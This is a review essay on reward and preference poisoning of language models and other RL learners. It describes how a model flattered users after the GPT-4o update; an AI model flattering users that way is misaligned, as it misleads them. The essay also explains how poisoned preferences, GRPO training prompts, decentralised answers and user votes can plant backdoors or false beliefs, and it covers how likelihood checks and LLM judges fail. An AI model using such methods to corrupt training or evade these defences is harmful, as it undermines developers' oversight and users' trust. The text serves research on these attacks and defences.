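The paper concludes that splitting a poisoning budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all on one. The gain over poisoning preferences alone is only seven percentage points, so the reversed preferences evidently account for most of the effect. The budget percentages also refer to different data sets, so the two attacks may not involve the same number of examples.

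With PPO, reversing 5% of the reward model's training pairs or poisoning 2% of the refusals had almost no effect alone, but doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models. This is probably because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If the model always refuses, a corrupted reward model has no harmful answers to reward. The poisoned fine-tuning makes the model write some. DPO doesn't have this limitation because its training pairs already contain harmful answers. The paper's text describes the smallest model as entirely resistant under PPO, but a caption attributes a largely successful set of results to it.

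The strong results in Sanderson and colleagues' paper all come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger throughout, although the paper presents the danger as coming from several attackers at once. When two attackers used different triggers, the later one dominated under DPO, and neither had much effect under PPO. Adding a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO also largely suppressed the backdoor.

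### Rewards from programs that check answers

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments. They argue that it is essentially immune to preference poisoning if a trusted operator runs the whole process centrally. GRPO scores answers with a fixed rule, so no outside preference labels enter training and an attacker cannot inject false ones.

The narrow claim is true almost by definition, since there are no labels to falsify. But the protection comes from the rule-based reward, not from GRPO, which could also use scores from a reward model trained on preferences. Training still depends on other outside data, including the problems themselves.

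Two months earlier, Guo and colleagues had shown that an attacker can manipulate the reward by poisoning only the training problems, without changing the program that checks answers. They added 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 ordinary training problems in mathematics, science or programming. These prompts made the reward for a correct answer depend on the model also complying with a harmful request, so a model that refused lost the reward.

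Averaged over five models and the three subjects, the share of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 14% before training to 69% after training with the poisoned prompts. (The paper's summary gives an average of 73%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) After training on clean problems alone, the share was 15%. The backdoor was hard to notice in ordinary use. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 65.0 on mathematics after training with the poisoned prompts and 64.7 after training without them, and its safety on prompts without the trigger was almost the same.

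This attack took place in the kind of central pipeline that Sanderson and colleagues assume, so a trusted operator is not enough protection. The operator would also need to check where the problems came from. That might be feasible here, because Guo and colleagues' trigger is a long set of instructions, which they acknowledge is easier to detect than the short phrases used against fine-tuning. Existing defences applied after training lowered the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

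The attack never alters a reward. Correct answers still receive 1 and missing answers receive 0. In this respect it resembles the tampered simulator used to plant backdoors in game-playing agents.

### When strangers write the answers

The condition about a trusted central operator matters most when many participants share the work. In decentralised GRPO, separate computers write answers to the training problems and exchange them as text. Each computer then scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what happens when some participants submit correct answers with unwanted text added.

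The attack works because GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. Suppose a group of 12 answers includes three from an attacker, all correct and all containing a slogan, and the other participants get three of their nine right. The six correct answers each have an advantage of 1, so half of the reinforced answers contain the slogan. The checking program correctly rewards these answers because it checks only the final answer and the format, but training also reinforces the slogan, which did not help make the answers correct. If all 12 answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and training on the group would not have reinforced anything, including the slogan.

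In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. They tried two defences. A likelihood check rejected answers containing words that the shared model was very unlikely to generate, and a separate language model judged whether an answer was correct and free of malicious content.

| Unwanted behaviour | Effect on honest participants' models | Likelihood check | Judge |
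| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a slogan | Almost 100% success within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Stopped it only after round 50 |
| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

Hiding the reference answers from participants did not help. The likelihood check works only if everyone trains the same model, and it misses false arithmetic because a small model might make the same mistake. In a separate test, the judge accepted 75% of high-quality honest solutions, so it would also discard a good deal of useful training data. A larger judge accepted 96% of honest solutions but also accepted 37% of solutions containing the slogan. None of the attackers tried to fool the defences.

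Blagoev and colleagues mentioned a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning but knew of no active system that paid its participants. Payment would give strangers a reason to join.

### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may not need to contribute training data directly. Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and some developers train on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker gets the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer if it is false.

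The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and an algorithm called KTO that learns directly from positive and negative votes. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. When the researchers later asked about an invented animal and offered two answers, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The model gave the false answer much more often when that answer was among the choices offered. When it had to answer in its own words, it almost always reverted to its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with just 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to teach it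 a new fact. With DPO in place of KTO, the paper reports effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, yet it describes the two algorithms' results as comparable.

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Guo and colleagues likewise found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. These results seem to conflict with earlier theory, cited by Yang and colleagues, that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the data set.

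Yang and colleagues' calculation suggests how both could be true. The total shift an attacker needs depends on how strongly the honest data count against the target policy. Honest comparisons about the same subject increase the shift needed, but comparisons about cooking don't make it harder to plant a false claim about an invented animal. A large data set therefore gives little protection on subjects that few honest users ask about.

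Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback in these experiments by assembling the votes themselves, and they trained on all of them. A commercial developer might filter votes, give them little weight or limit how many it takes from one account, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. Their largest test had only about 10,000 examples, so the finding about absolute numbers may not extend to millions of votes.

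### A simulated wireless network

Studies of applied systems outside language models face a similar gap between simulation and deployment. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, soft actor-critic controls a transmitter and a reflecting surface that steers its signal. The network uses radio frequencies licensed to other users and must not interfere with those users. The reward is the total data rate minus a penalty for using too much energy. An attacker who hijacked the feedback link could in principle carry out the attack described earlier, which inverts or shrinks the reward when the learner is doing well.

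In results averaged over ten random seeds, both versions of the attack lowered the data rate, and the drop was larger when the attacker intervened at a lower level of performance. At one setting, shrinking the reward did more damage than inverting it, even though shrinking changes each reward by less.

The defence clips each reward to a fixed range, then discards it if it lies too far from the average of recently accepted rewards. It kept the data rate higher under the inversion attack, but the paper reports no test against an attack that shrinks rewards, which should be much harder to detect. If accepted rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reward of 1.2 inverted to −1.2 stands out clearly. If the attacker instead multiplies the original reward by 0.6, the result is 0.72, which is within one standard deviation of the average.

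Discarding inverted rewards also removes records of good behaviour, because the attacker inverts rewards only when the learner does well. The effect is much the same as if the attacker had dropped those records. The strictest setting in the paper, one standard deviation, would also reject about a third of untampered rewards if they followed a normal distribution. The filter also needs a short period without tampering to learn what normal rewards look like. The paper suggests that the filter would handle many other kinds of manipulation, such as spikes and biased shifts. But its average is meant to follow gradual changes in the environment, so an attacker who shifted rewards slowly enough could shift the average too.

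### Demonstrations and incidents

All of these results are demonstrations in which researchers attacked models they were training themselves. This includes the delayed-reward attacks, which were tested in Atari games without compromising a real robot's scheduler. None of the papers documents an attack on the reward of a deployed system.

The most often cited incident, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, shows that users can manipulate a deployed system, but it is not evidence that reward poisoning works. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had induced it to post racist and other abusive messages. In its public explanation, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not mention a reward signal or reinforcement learning. Some of the offensive posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat their words, which requires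 no learning.

A closer case involved reward but no known attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Hillel and colleagues cite this as a risk of learning from user feedback. The incident suggests that feedback can change a widely used model for the worse, but not that a few hostile users could control how it changes.

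Microsoft (2026) describes memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or false facts in a deployed assistant's stored memory, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. The effect can last, but unlike reward poisoning, the attack changes no reward and the model learns nothing. Fake clicks and reviews could more plausibly corrupt a learner's reward, since recommender systems may train on them. Public accounts of such fraud seldom reveal whether the system used reinforcement learning or whether its policy changed.

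The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks have not happened. Guo and colleagues' poisoned models performed normally on standard tests, so a developer with such a model would have seen nothing to report. If an attack ruined training, the developer would notice the failure but might blame a software fault and start again. Companies also have little incentive to publish either kind of failure.

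The lack of reports suggests that conspicuous attacks on the rewards of public systems are uncommon, because users would notice the results as quickly as they did with Tay. It is much weaker evidence that such attacks are infeasible, since attackers may not have needed them while planting text in a prompt or a memory was easier.
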